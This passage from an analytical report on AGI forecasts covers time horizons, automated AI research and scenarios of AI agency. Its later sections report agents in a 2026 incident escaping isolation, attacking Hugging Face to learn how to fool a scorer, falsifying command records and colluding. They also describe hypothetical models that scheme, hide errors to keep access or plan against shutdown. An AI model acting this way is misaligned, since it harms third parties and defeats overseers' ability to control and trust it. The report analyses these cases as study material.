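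Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gives much earlier dates. In July 2026 its forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the first general AI system (about 1,900). In 2020 the community's median forecast for AGI was about 2070, according to Sarma and colleagues.

The 2032 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because the two groups are predicting different things. The institute's threshold is AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus uses concrete tests so that its question can eventually be settled, and Sarma and colleagues think this makes its dates earlier.

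The institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is a reason to doubt its panel's later date. The Metaculus date could still be wrong, because experts can underestimate progress on tests and still be right that tests leave out most of what an occupation requires.

### From a 16-hour task to a month of work

Readers can use METR's time horizons to make a rough forecast without asking experts. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for a 50 per cent success rate, on tasks that mostly involve software.

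A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times the 16-hour horizon. Reaching it takes log₂(167 ÷ 16), or about 3.4 doublings. That would take about 14 months at the recent doubling time of four months, or 24 months at the longer-run doubling time of seven months.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for important work. At an 80 per cent success rate, METR's time horizon is only 3.1 hours, about 5.8 doublings short of 167 hours. The table counts from spring 2026.

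| Success rate | Starting horizon | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | At least 16 hours | 14 months: spring 2027 | 24 months: spring 2028 |
| 80 per cent | 3.1 hours | 23 months: early 2028 | 40 months: summer 2029 |

Someone who requires reliable month-long work and trusts the slower trend will forecast a date more than two years later than someone who makes the opposite choices, even though both use the same measurements. In a similar calculation, Sarma and colleagues expected week-long projects by the late 2020s on the slower trend, or as early as late 2026 on the faster one. Starting from 16 hours, even the slower trend reaches a 40-hour week at 50 per cent success in about nine months, around the end of 2026.

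METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It uses the way a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer to estimate the model's time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. If a model still does well on nearly all the longest tasks, there are too few failures to locate that length, and the estimate depends on the shape of the curve METR fits. In March 2026, METR corrected its modelling, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

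A 20 per cent error would shift the dates by only a month or two. The 16-hour figure is a larger source of uncertainty because it is a lower bound. If the true figure was 32 hours, AI is one doubling closer to handling a month of work, and the wait until it can do so with 50 per cent success falls to about 10 or 17 months.

A model with a 167-hour horizon would not necessarily be AGI. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can usually check, while an employee's month includes vague requests, colleagues who change their minds and mistakes that nobody notices until later. A model could have a month-long horizon on METR's tests and still forget in its second week on a job what a client said in the first. The trend could also slow or accelerate, for instance if computing power ran short or if AI systems began to speed up their own development.

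### The Lawfare case against 2027

Some national-security writers do argue about dates. Kannegieter (2024) criticised the prediction of AGI by 2027 in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article published in the legal and security publication Lawfare eight months before *AI 2027* appeared. He was responding to *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner argued that AI had advanced from the level of a preschooler to that of a clever high-school student in four years, and that a similar increase in computing power would take it beyond the best human researchers. At the time, he was raising money for an investment fund based on this argument.

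Kannegieter rejects the starting point, that GPT-4 matched a high-school student. GPT-4 could write a shopping list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can, but a teenager would not invent court cases for a legal brief. If the model matched high-school students, it would already be doing many of the jobs they do. He argues that human and machine abilities are so different that placing both on one scale conceals what the machine lacks.

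He also argued that language models cannot reason and only reproduce patterns from their training data. GPT-4's accuracy at arithmetic never passed 10 per cent once the numbers had five digits. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation, the best model scored 43 per cent in July 2024, while people averaged 84 per cent.

This obstacle has weakened the most. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, verified a score of 97.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on the original series in July 2026. In March it had released a harder, interactive series, on which the best frontier model scored about 0.5 per cent. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on this harder series in the foundation's standard set-up, and 99.9 per cent with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Sceptics can no longer use ARC to show that models fail at unfamiliar problems,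 although high scores may still reflect methods suited to these particular puzzles, as Sarma and colleagues caution about an earlier series.

Kannegieter also doubted "unhobbling", Aschenbrenner's word for getting more out of a model by giving it tools or letting it work through a problem in steps. He thought a model without common sense would choose the wrong tools and steps. This objection has weakened too, because agents that succeed at 16-hour software tasks half the time evidently choose well enough to do a lot of useful work.

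The shortage of data is harder to judge. Kannegieter cites a median estimate of 2028 for when developers will run out of high-quality public text, and says copyright lawsuits could take away some of what they have. AI-generated text may also contaminate the supply. Progress has continued so far, but the text is not expected to run out until 2028. In programming and mathematics, developers can get around the shortage because models can learn from attempts that a computer checks. Much other expertise can't be checked this way and has never been written down. Kannegieter quotes two writers who mention master chefs and the basketball player LeBron James, who may be unable to explain how they do what they do. If choosing good research questions is a skill of this kind, the shortage is still an obstacle to automating AI research.

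His point about hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that models produce, has held up best. Errors accumulate in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and never corrects itself, has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰). Agents must have become better at catching their own errors for their time horizons to have grown so much. But the horizon still falls from 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate to 3.1 hours at 80 per cent, and an employer might want a success rate of 99 per cent.

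Kannegieter could therefore be right about the year even though some of his reasons have since weakened. He claimed only that overcoming the obstacles would take new tools and more time, not that any of them was permanent. He was closer to the forecasters on timing than their title suggests, since Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030, which implies a less than even chance of one arriving by the end of 2027.

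They differ more over the value of a few extra years. Kannegieter fears that leaders who expect a decisive race within three years could justify almost anything to win it, such as nationalising laboratories or excluding foreign researchers. He compares this with the domino theory, the Cold War belief that if one country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. That belief helped lead the United States into the Vietnam War. Another decade would allow time for safety research and for building trust between governments. But if a government counted on that decade and AGI arrived in three years, it would have lost the chance to use even those three years.

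## Automated AI research or slow adoption as the engine of change

How much could happen in Kannegieter's extra decade depends on what drives the change. In *AI 2027*, AI systems improve AI, mostly inside one company and out of public view. National-security analysts pay more attention to diffusion, the spread of an existing technology into firms, armies and governments. A model could transform a laboratory while barely affecting the economy, or transform the economy without speeding up AI research.

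### The feedback loop in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, the progress multiplier is the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress. It rises from 1.5 with Agent-1 to 50 with Agent-4. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure it against an imaginary version of the company that cannot use AI systems newer than 2024 for this research.

A better model raises the multiplier, which brings the next model sooner, which raises the multiplier again. But progress also gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. The table shows Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimates for each step, first for people working without AI and then with a multiplier that grows during the step. Both sets of estimates assume no increase in computing power for training.

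| Step | People alone | Multiplier, start to end | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | About 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | About 2 months |

Each step would take people working alone about five times as long as the one before, so the loop speeds up only if the multiplier grows more than fivefold per step. If it grew more slowly, each step would take longer than the last and the explosion would fizzle out. Kokotajlo and Lifland can't rule this out. Their 80 per cent interval for how long the last step would take people alone runs from 2.4 to a million years, and they say the whole forecast relies substantially on intuition.

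### Why computing power and experiments limit the loop

The first multiplier in the table is only 5, although Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster. Researchers also have to choose an experiment, wait for it to run and interpret the result, and the superhuman coder does little to speed up those steps.

Fast coding still helps indirectly. A company can give most of its chips to its most urgent project, because the team will have the next experiment ready almost as soon as the last one finishes. Automated coders can also design smaller experiments, find bugs before a run starts and stop a failing run early. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply their estimates of these effects to get a combined factor of 5.8, then settle on 5, which they call a guess.

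An automated researcher that thinks 30 times faster gets only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland infer from informal polls of researchers, one with six respondents, that such a cut would slow progress to about 22 per cent of its previous rate. The automated researcher is then about 7 times as productive (30 × 0.22). They multiply this by 3 for having many more copies and by 2.5 for making every copy as good as the best human, then roughly halve the result because the copies share the same blind spots. This gives 26, close to the 25 in the table.

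They also tried the method they had used for the coder, multiplying separate estimates for each kind of help. They rejected the result, 417, because it felt too high, and they acknowledge that this is a reason to doubt the coder's multiplier of 5 as well.

Computing power for experiments is clearly important to the companies. OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power on experiments in 2024 and 10 per cent on final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues cite in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). It is less clear whether more researchers can make up for too few chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call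 the findings inconclusive.

### The slowest fifth of the work

Amdahl's law describes how much faster a process gets when only part of it speeds up. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work 50 times faster. That part now takes 1.6 days. If the other 20 days of work don't speed up, the project takes 21.6 days, which is about 4.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only 5 times as fast.

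The result changes a great deal if the remaining 20 per cent speeds up too.

| Speed of the remaining 20 per cent | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 21.6 days | 4.6 times |
| Twice as fast | 11.6 days | 8.6 times |
| Ten times as fast | 3.6 days | 28 times |
| Fifty times as fast | 2 days | 50 times |

Agent-4's multiplier of 50 is believable only if AI can speed up practically everything, including the 20 per cent. If those 20 days are spent waiting for 20 experiments, thinking faster won't shorten the wait, but choosing better experiments might. A researcher who could learn as much from two well-chosen experiments would cut the wait to two days, and the project would go 28 times as fast.

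Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore emphasize "research taste", the ability to choose experiments. They surveyed eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company whose researchers were all as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one whose researchers were all average. They also think AI could eventually become at least 1,000 times better than people at choosing experiments. They expect sharply diminishing returns without such gains. If taste cannot improve much beyond the best humans, the multiplier would probably be nearer 5, which would still mean five years of algorithmic progress in one.

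Analysts who stress adoption, by contrast, have to believe that the slow part is large outside the laboratory and that AI can do little to shorten it. Suppose a defence ministry needs 100 weeks to buy a radar and bring it into service. Clerk, the imaginary office model, does the 20 weeks of tenders and contracts 50 times faster, but manufacturing, field trials and crew training still take 80 weeks. The radar enters service after 80.4 weeks, only about 1.2 times as fast. A much smarter successor to Clerk would hardly improve on this unless it could also shorten the trials or run the factory.

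### The case for slow diffusion

In past technological revolutions, the country that invented a technology did not necessarily gain the most power from it. According to Sarma and colleagues, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in 2024 that this power depended on which country built the institutions to spread the technology across its economy. This supports the argument in Stokes's CNAS report that a state has to apply AGI to gain power from it. It also makes the theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* look less decisive, because a spy who copies a model's weights does not also get the thousands of firms and offices that have learned to use it.

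Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI, like earlier general-purpose technologies, will take decades to transform the economy. Sarma and colleagues draw on the essay to list several causes of delay. Deployment may need robots, factories and regulators' approval. Organisations have to change how they work, and workers or voters may resist. These delays could occur even if AI keeps improving, so economic sceptics can accept an early date for AGI.

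Electrification shows why the delay can be so long. Many early factories replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the building around the flow of work. This required new buildings, new machines and managers who knew how to use them. An insurer that gives every claims handler a chatbot may be at the same stage as those early factories. It could gain much more by redesigning the claims process, but for a while this would cost money and disrupt the work. Economists call this pattern, in which measured productivity lags or dips before it rises, the productivity J-curve.

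People who expect rapid diffusion reply that AI, unlike electricity, needs no new buildings and could help install itself. As Sarma and colleagues describe this view, very capable AI could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and remove obstacles to its own deployment, while anyone who waited to adopt it would fall behind competitors.

This reply is strong for delays that consist of office work. It is weaker where people need a track record, since a hospital cannot collect five years of safety data in a month, or where someone has to give permission. A system could draft a new liability law overnight, but a parliament would still have to pass it. Governments could waive such rules, as the American and Chinese governments do in the special economic zones of *AI 2027*, but then diffusion depends on a political decision as well as on capability.

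### Evidence on automated AI research

Anthropic's new index is one of the most direct measures of AI's role in AI research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company's model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development by this measure as of August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it does not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

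The 26 per cent figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster research goes. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The gain could be larger if Claude also helps with the rest. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for measuring AI's share of the work, and that using AI systems to judge AI-generated work is a problem.

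Anthropic has also met a bottleneck of the kind that Amdahl's law predicts. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but people still have to review the code. Review is now the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company could remove this bottleneck by letting AI review the code too, but it would lose a check on the AI.

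There are also early signs of research taste. A 2026 report from the Institute for Progress (IFP) describes a project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement on an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers achieved 23 per cent in a similar time, five to seven days. In another Anthropic test, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for 2025 models. These are the company's own tests, and making one better decision than a person is much easier than directing a research programme for a year.

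If the loop were already strong, AI capabilities should be improving faster than before. IFP found conflicting evidence. Anthropic's benchmarks suggest that its Mythos models have started a new, steeper trend, but as of August 2026 Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up. Both could be accurate if one company had pulled ahead, or if Anthropic's tests favoured the skills its models had gained. Sarma and colleagues add that companies may need more and more automation just to maintain the present pace as ideas become harder to find. In that case the share of automated research could approach 100 per cent without an explosion.

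### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, algorithmic improvements that cut the computing power needed for the same results by a factor of 2.7 are worth about 6.5 points on the index. If each point raises research productivity by about 15 per cent, the improved models speed up research enough to produce another gain of about the same size, and the loop sustains itself. Below 15 per cent, each gain is smaller than the last.

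Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points gives that rate. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so the loop may be weaker still.

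However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the first 12 would have added about 6 per cent and each of the last four about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Nobody has shown that this happened, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold, which would lower the threshold in their formula to about 7 per cent. The loop would already be strong enough to meet that. But the threshold could also be higher than they calculate. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If companies are increasing their research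 effort faster than the formula assumes, each unit of effort is producing less progress, and the threshold is above 15 per cent.

Two of the authors discuss the result in a research note for METR (2026), where they call the calculation very loose and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In a pilot study that METR (2025) published before most of this evidence existed, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that one measure of AI progress would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent.

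Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. AI might become far better at tasks that a computer can check, such as optimising code or proving theorems, and improve slowly at everything else. These rapid gains can also reach a limit. If software already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, automated research can at most double its efficiency. A narrow acceleration would partly vindicate both communities, because progress would be rapid inside the laboratories but its effects outside them would be slow. *AI 2027* depends on a broader acceleration, because its systems go on to surpass people at politics and persuasion.

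### Evidence on adoption

The economic effects of AI still seem small. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

Some firms have adopted AI more extensively than the average firm. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* report found that 77 per cent of business uses of Claude through its programming interface followed automation patterns, compared with about half in the ordinary chat application. These firms, which mostly used Claude for coding and office tasks, were early adopters, so their behaviour shows what is possible but is weak evidence of how quickly others will follow.

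AI adoption should be fastest in software, and AI-written code has spread. The Next Web reported that by mid-2026, Claude Code accounted for 4.5 per cent of all public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. But if companies write much more code while still testing it, approving it and turning it into finished products for sale at the old speed, their customers will notice only a small part of the increase.

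Self-reports can mislead on both research and adoption. In a METR trial using early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold. But the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason to distrust both Anthropic's fourfold figure and an executive's impression that nothing has changed.

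Weak economic effects are only weak evidence against the research loop, which could run inside a laboratory for months before its effects appeared in economic data. They are also weak evidence that diffusion will remain slow. Electricity had a similarly slow start, so the same figures are consistent with both a technology that will never matter much and one that will eventually transform the economy.

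Automated research and adoption also affect each other. Revenue from adoption pays for the chips that AI research needs. If firms stopped buying AI, laboratories might run short of computing power just as they automated their research, although investors' expectations now finance much of their spending. Research and adoption also compete for chips. IFP suggests that if automated research became too dangerous, governments should encourage companies to move chips and staff from it into safety work and new applications. That would slow automated research and speed up adoption.

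### What would favour each engine

To judge whether automated research is driving change, independent measurements of progress would be better evidence than the share of code that AI writes. If Epoch AI's index rose well above its trend for a year or more while computing power grew no faster than before, automated research would be a likely cause. A laboratory could test the feedback loop between better models and faster research more directly by giving randomly chosen teams a newer model but no extra chips. If those teams achieved at least 15 per cent more for each extra point the newer model scored on the index, the loop would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition. If they wrote much more code but made discoveries no faster, the slowest fifth of the work would still be limiting progress.

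If slow adoption drives change, there should be large differences between organisations that have the same models. For example, if two countries could both buy Clerk, but only the one that had reorganised its offices and armed forces became richer or stronger, access to the model would not have been enough. Falling installation times would instead be evidence that AI can deploy itself. A bank might need 18 months to install Clerk but only three to install its successor, with the same regulators and old databases. If installation times kept falling like this across many industries, historical comparisons with electricity would become much less useful.

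A laboratory could already be making rapid progress before any of these adoption measures changed, so a government would also need information from the laboratories.

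## How much agency the scenarios give to AI systems

A government might learn from a laboratory how fast the lab's models are improving, but not whether they will do as people ask. The scenarios differ greatly on whether AI systems will do so, depending on the role each scenario gives them.

An AI system is an instrument if a state, company or person uses it for their own purposes. It malfunctions if it does something its users did not want but has no aim beyond its task. It is an actor if it has goals of its own and plans how to achieve them, including how to get around people who would object. An actor does not have to be conscious or hostile.

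Suppose a ministry gives Clerk, the imaginary office model of 2029, a backlog of 40,000 permit applications. If Clerk rejects everyone from an opposition district on the minister's orders, it is an instrument, no matter how much of the planning it does. If it approves thousands of applications unread because the ministry measures its work by the number of files closed, it is malfunctioning. If it hides its errors from an auditor to keep its access to the ministry's systems after the job ends, it is an actor.

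Some cases fall between these roles. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 follow-up to its scenario, a hospital network asks a model called Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses medicine. Neuro-2 removes a rarely used safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. Researchers at its developer discover that the model had identified the risk of an overdose and did not warn the engineers. That is worse than an ordinary bug, but Neuro-2's goal was still only to speed up the software, so this is a malfunction. Agent-4, in the same story, is an actor because it has long-term goals that conflict with its developers' and draws up contingency plans for being shut down.

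One way to classify an agent that exceeds its instructions is to ask what it would do if the task disappeared. Suppose Clerk breaks into a locked folder to find a missing form, and the applicant then withdraws. If Clerk then leaves the folder alone, the break-in was a means of finishing the task. If it keeps the password for later, it may have started to seek access for its own sake. The test works badly for open-ended tasks, because a system told to keep an office running indefinitely would have reason to collect passwords and resist being switched off even if it had no other goal.

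### The roles in each scenario

The table classifies the main scenarios by the role that does most to decide the outcome.

| Scenario | Main role of AI | How it affects the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition of Democracies, Cold War 2, the New '90s, Authoritarian Advantage, Mushroom Cloud Computing | Instrument | States and companies gain power from AGI or try to keep it from a rival |
| The Wild Frontier | Malfunction, alongside misuse | Careless developers release systems that behave dangerously |
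| The Corked Bottle | Malfunction | An accident frightens governments into a treaty |
| The AGI Coup | Actor | AGI systems pursue their own goals and take control |
| CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* | Mainly instrument | Two governments try to turn AGI into national power |
| The Canadian scenarios, except Rogue ASI | Mainly instrument | People use AI to compete, attack or dominate |
| Rogue ASI | Actor | A superintelligence deceives people and then disempowers them |
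| *AI 2027* | Actor by the end | The goals of the leading system determine what happens to humanity |

The Wild Frontier is the hardest of RAND's worlds to classify by how much agency AI has. Criminals and companies use AGI as a tool, but poorly tested systems also damage infrastructure. Some systems tell users they are working properly while pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Pavel and colleagues call this a malfunction, although a system that lies to protect its goals is close to being an actor. Unlike in the AGI Coup, these systems never take power together.

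In the five worlds where AGI is an instrument, it remains one largely by assumption. For the Coalition of Democracies, Pavel and colleagues assume that policymakers and developers can make AGI reliable and keep its behaviour in line with human priorities. They call this assumption significant and note that it is independent of those they make about geopolitics and markets. The New '90s also depends on successful alignment. A planner who prepares for either world without checking whether alignment is likely to succeed could find that America has won the race to AGI but cannot control the system it built.

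RAND's exercises give AI more agency than most of its written scenarios do. Predd and colleagues ran one of these exercises, a game called Robot Insurgency, four times. According to RAND's full report, AI in this game controls robots, drones and the control systems for water and power supplies. In a real crisis like this, officials might not know at first what role the AI was playing. If they blamed a foreign government for a malfunction and retaliated, they could start a war.

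### The goals of Agent-3 and Agent-4

In *AI 2027*, the models' role changes as they improve. OpenBrain uses Agent-1 as a tool, Agent-3 is misaligned but doesn't plot against anyone, and Agent-4 pursues its own goals. The committee's vote on whether to slow down matters so much only because of those goals. If Agent-4 had been loyal, continuing would have been safe, and slowing down would have given up America's lead for nothing.

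The AI Futures Project's goals supplement, which Kokotajlo wrote, explains how a model might acquire such goals. The model first learns to predict text, which lets it imitate many characters. Further training fixes one of them, such as a helpful and honest assistant. The company then trains the model on long tasks that it has to carry out alone, and this distorts the character. Honesty sometimes gets in the way of a high score, so the model starts to interpret honesty more loosely. Information and resources help with almost any task, and it takes effort to work out each time why they are useful, so the model begins to pursue them for their own sake.

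Eventually the model's goals settle, and it learns to behave well in training whatever those goals are. Once huge numbers of copies are running the company's research, they may scheme to achieve their goals. According to the supplement, whether they do depends on how strongly the original character emphasised honesty and how much later training distorted it.

An experiment shows how training can produce the wrong goal. Researchers trained a tiny neural network to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. During training, going to the corner had earned the same reward as looking for cheese, so the reward could not determine which goal the network learned. The supplement calls the experiment a toy example, and it does not show that a model would learn to seek power.

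Kokotajlo also considers the possibility that a model's only goal would be high scores, because any other goal would sometimes lower its score and training would then remove that goal. But he notes that most people are not obsessed with the reward system in their brains that shapes their learning. A safety team could test for score-seeking by setting up situations in which a model earns a high score for doing something its instructions clearly forbid.

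Three of the forecasters estimated how likely each kind of goal was to be prominent in Agent-3's behaviour. Several kinds can be prominent at once, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| What guides Agent-3 | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its written instructions | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What its developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
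| High scores | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that accompanied high scores, including power and resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different circumstances | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Several goals balanced against one another | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The forecasters call themselves "extremely uncertain", and their estimates in the table differ widely. Kokotajlo's probability that high scores would be important was ten times Larsen's, and Larsen gave 90 per cent to "something else". The specific goals in the story are less likely than a reader would infer from most of these numbers. Lifland told Daniel Filan in the AXRP interview that they had given perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to AI systems coming to value things like power as ends in themselves, though he was not sure of the figure.

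The forecasters agreed most about a model having different goals in different circumstances. Such a model might obey every explicit prohibition and otherwise do whatever earned the highest score. It could be a reliable tool in routine work but behave quite differently in a situation its training never covered, so months of good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do in a crisis. This system is less single-minded than Agent-4, but the estimates are for Agent-3, and the forecasters expect further training to distort Agent-4's goals more.

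Even the word "goals" may be too strong. In a discussion under the forum version, *What goals will AIs have?*, the author wondered whether "traits", "principles" or "virtues" would have been better. A system that dislikes telling lies is safer than one that wants to minimize lying in the world, because the second might take control of other people to stop them from lying.

### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

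In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models under reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine what the agents had done and why. Their report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

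OpenAI's agents also acted without authorisation on other occasions. They had been using message boards of this kind during training since May, and a model gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 26 June. Agents kept compromising OpenAI's infrastructure after Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

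Early accounts portrayed the attack as overzealous cheating on a test. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander wrote that the AI thought Hugging Face might have the answers to its test. Fortune (2026) went further in July, saying the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

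The agents' written reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues had access to, shows that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and some soon worked out how to produce the codes that would count as success. They believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, rather than to steal answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

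This is mostly a case of task completion gone wrong. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and like Neuro-2 they accepted harm they could see. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of some commands, but the ones the investigators saw were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to trick the scorer.

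The agents' help for one another is harder to explain. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and agents that acted as recruiters pressed others to do the same. Those who agreed often had little to lose, because recruiters looked for agents that were running out of budget or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. But helping did nothing for their own tasks, and nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do it, so concern for their own scores alone would not explain it. Wijk and colleagues did find a general inclination to help peers, which is the best evidence in this case of a goal that did not come from the task.

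*Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate* (2026) argues that press coverage exaggerated the models' agency and obscured the role of the people who trained and tested them. Laboratories deliberately build models that keep trying, and the same abilities make them good hackers. This is a fair criticism of articles in which the AI simply "goes rogue", and it shows that OpenAI bears much of the responsibility. But it does not settle whether the agents had goals, because goals can also come from training, as Agent-4's do.

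The investigation has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. Because the transcripts were so long, the researchers relied heavily on AI tools, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse. METR wants investigators to examine both questions after such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

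OpenAI could test the task-completion reading more directly by recreating the situation in a sealed environment and telling the agents halfway through that the test was cancelled and no score would count. If they stopped, they had probably been acting for the score, but if they kept collecting access, OpenAI would have much stronger evidence of goals that outlast a task. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. That could be right on either reading, because a more capable system could do far more damage even if it were only pursuing a score.

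### The four assumptions behind the AGI Coup

In RAND's "AGI Coup" scenario, a few companies rush AGI into valuable jobs, and armed forces come to rely on it. The systems cooperate and become so essential that people who notice them misbehaving cannot turn them off. Pavel and colleagues list four assumptions this requires.

The AI-safety scenarios assume that capable AI systems can come to seek goals that are against humanity's interests. They cite experiments in which systems learned unintended goals, and theoretical work suggesting that many kinds of autonomous agent would seek power. The Hugging Face attack is a real case of agents gaining unauthorised access. But the agents sought that access for a test that would soon be over, so the attack is only weak evidence that AI systems will develop the lasting goals that the coup requires.

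They also assume that human oversight and technical safeguards will fail. People tend to defer to automated systems, especially when they must decide quickly or cannot easily check the result. Some developers plan to use AI to design and supervise more advanced AI, which could let errors build up from one system to the next. The July attack partly supports this assumption, since the agents worked together for days and the investigators' AI tools missed some of the falsified records. Yet the agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer in the period studied, and Hugging Face shut them out. Pavel and colleagues themselves observe that many safety measures for nuclear reactors, airliners and cars followed costly accidents. AI companies could also learn from their early accidents if those accidents are survivable.

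The assumption that AI systems will collude effectively has gained the most support since RAND published the scenario. In 2025, Pavel and colleagues could cite only early research on collusion between language models, and said they were assuming it on a larger scale than anyone had shown. A year later, hundreds of agents were dividing up work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments, though they sometimes coordinated poorly and some of their efforts broke down in conflict. The agents were also very similar. According to Greenblatt, an unreleased OpenAI model was the main one involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. All were trying to pass the same benchmark. In the AGI Coup, by contrast, systems from competing companies, with different jobs, would have to find a common cause.

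Pavel and colleagues add that people might voluntarily hand more and more authority to AGI because it was more efficient, which would give misaligned systems an opening even if they did not collude. They describe this as highly speculative.

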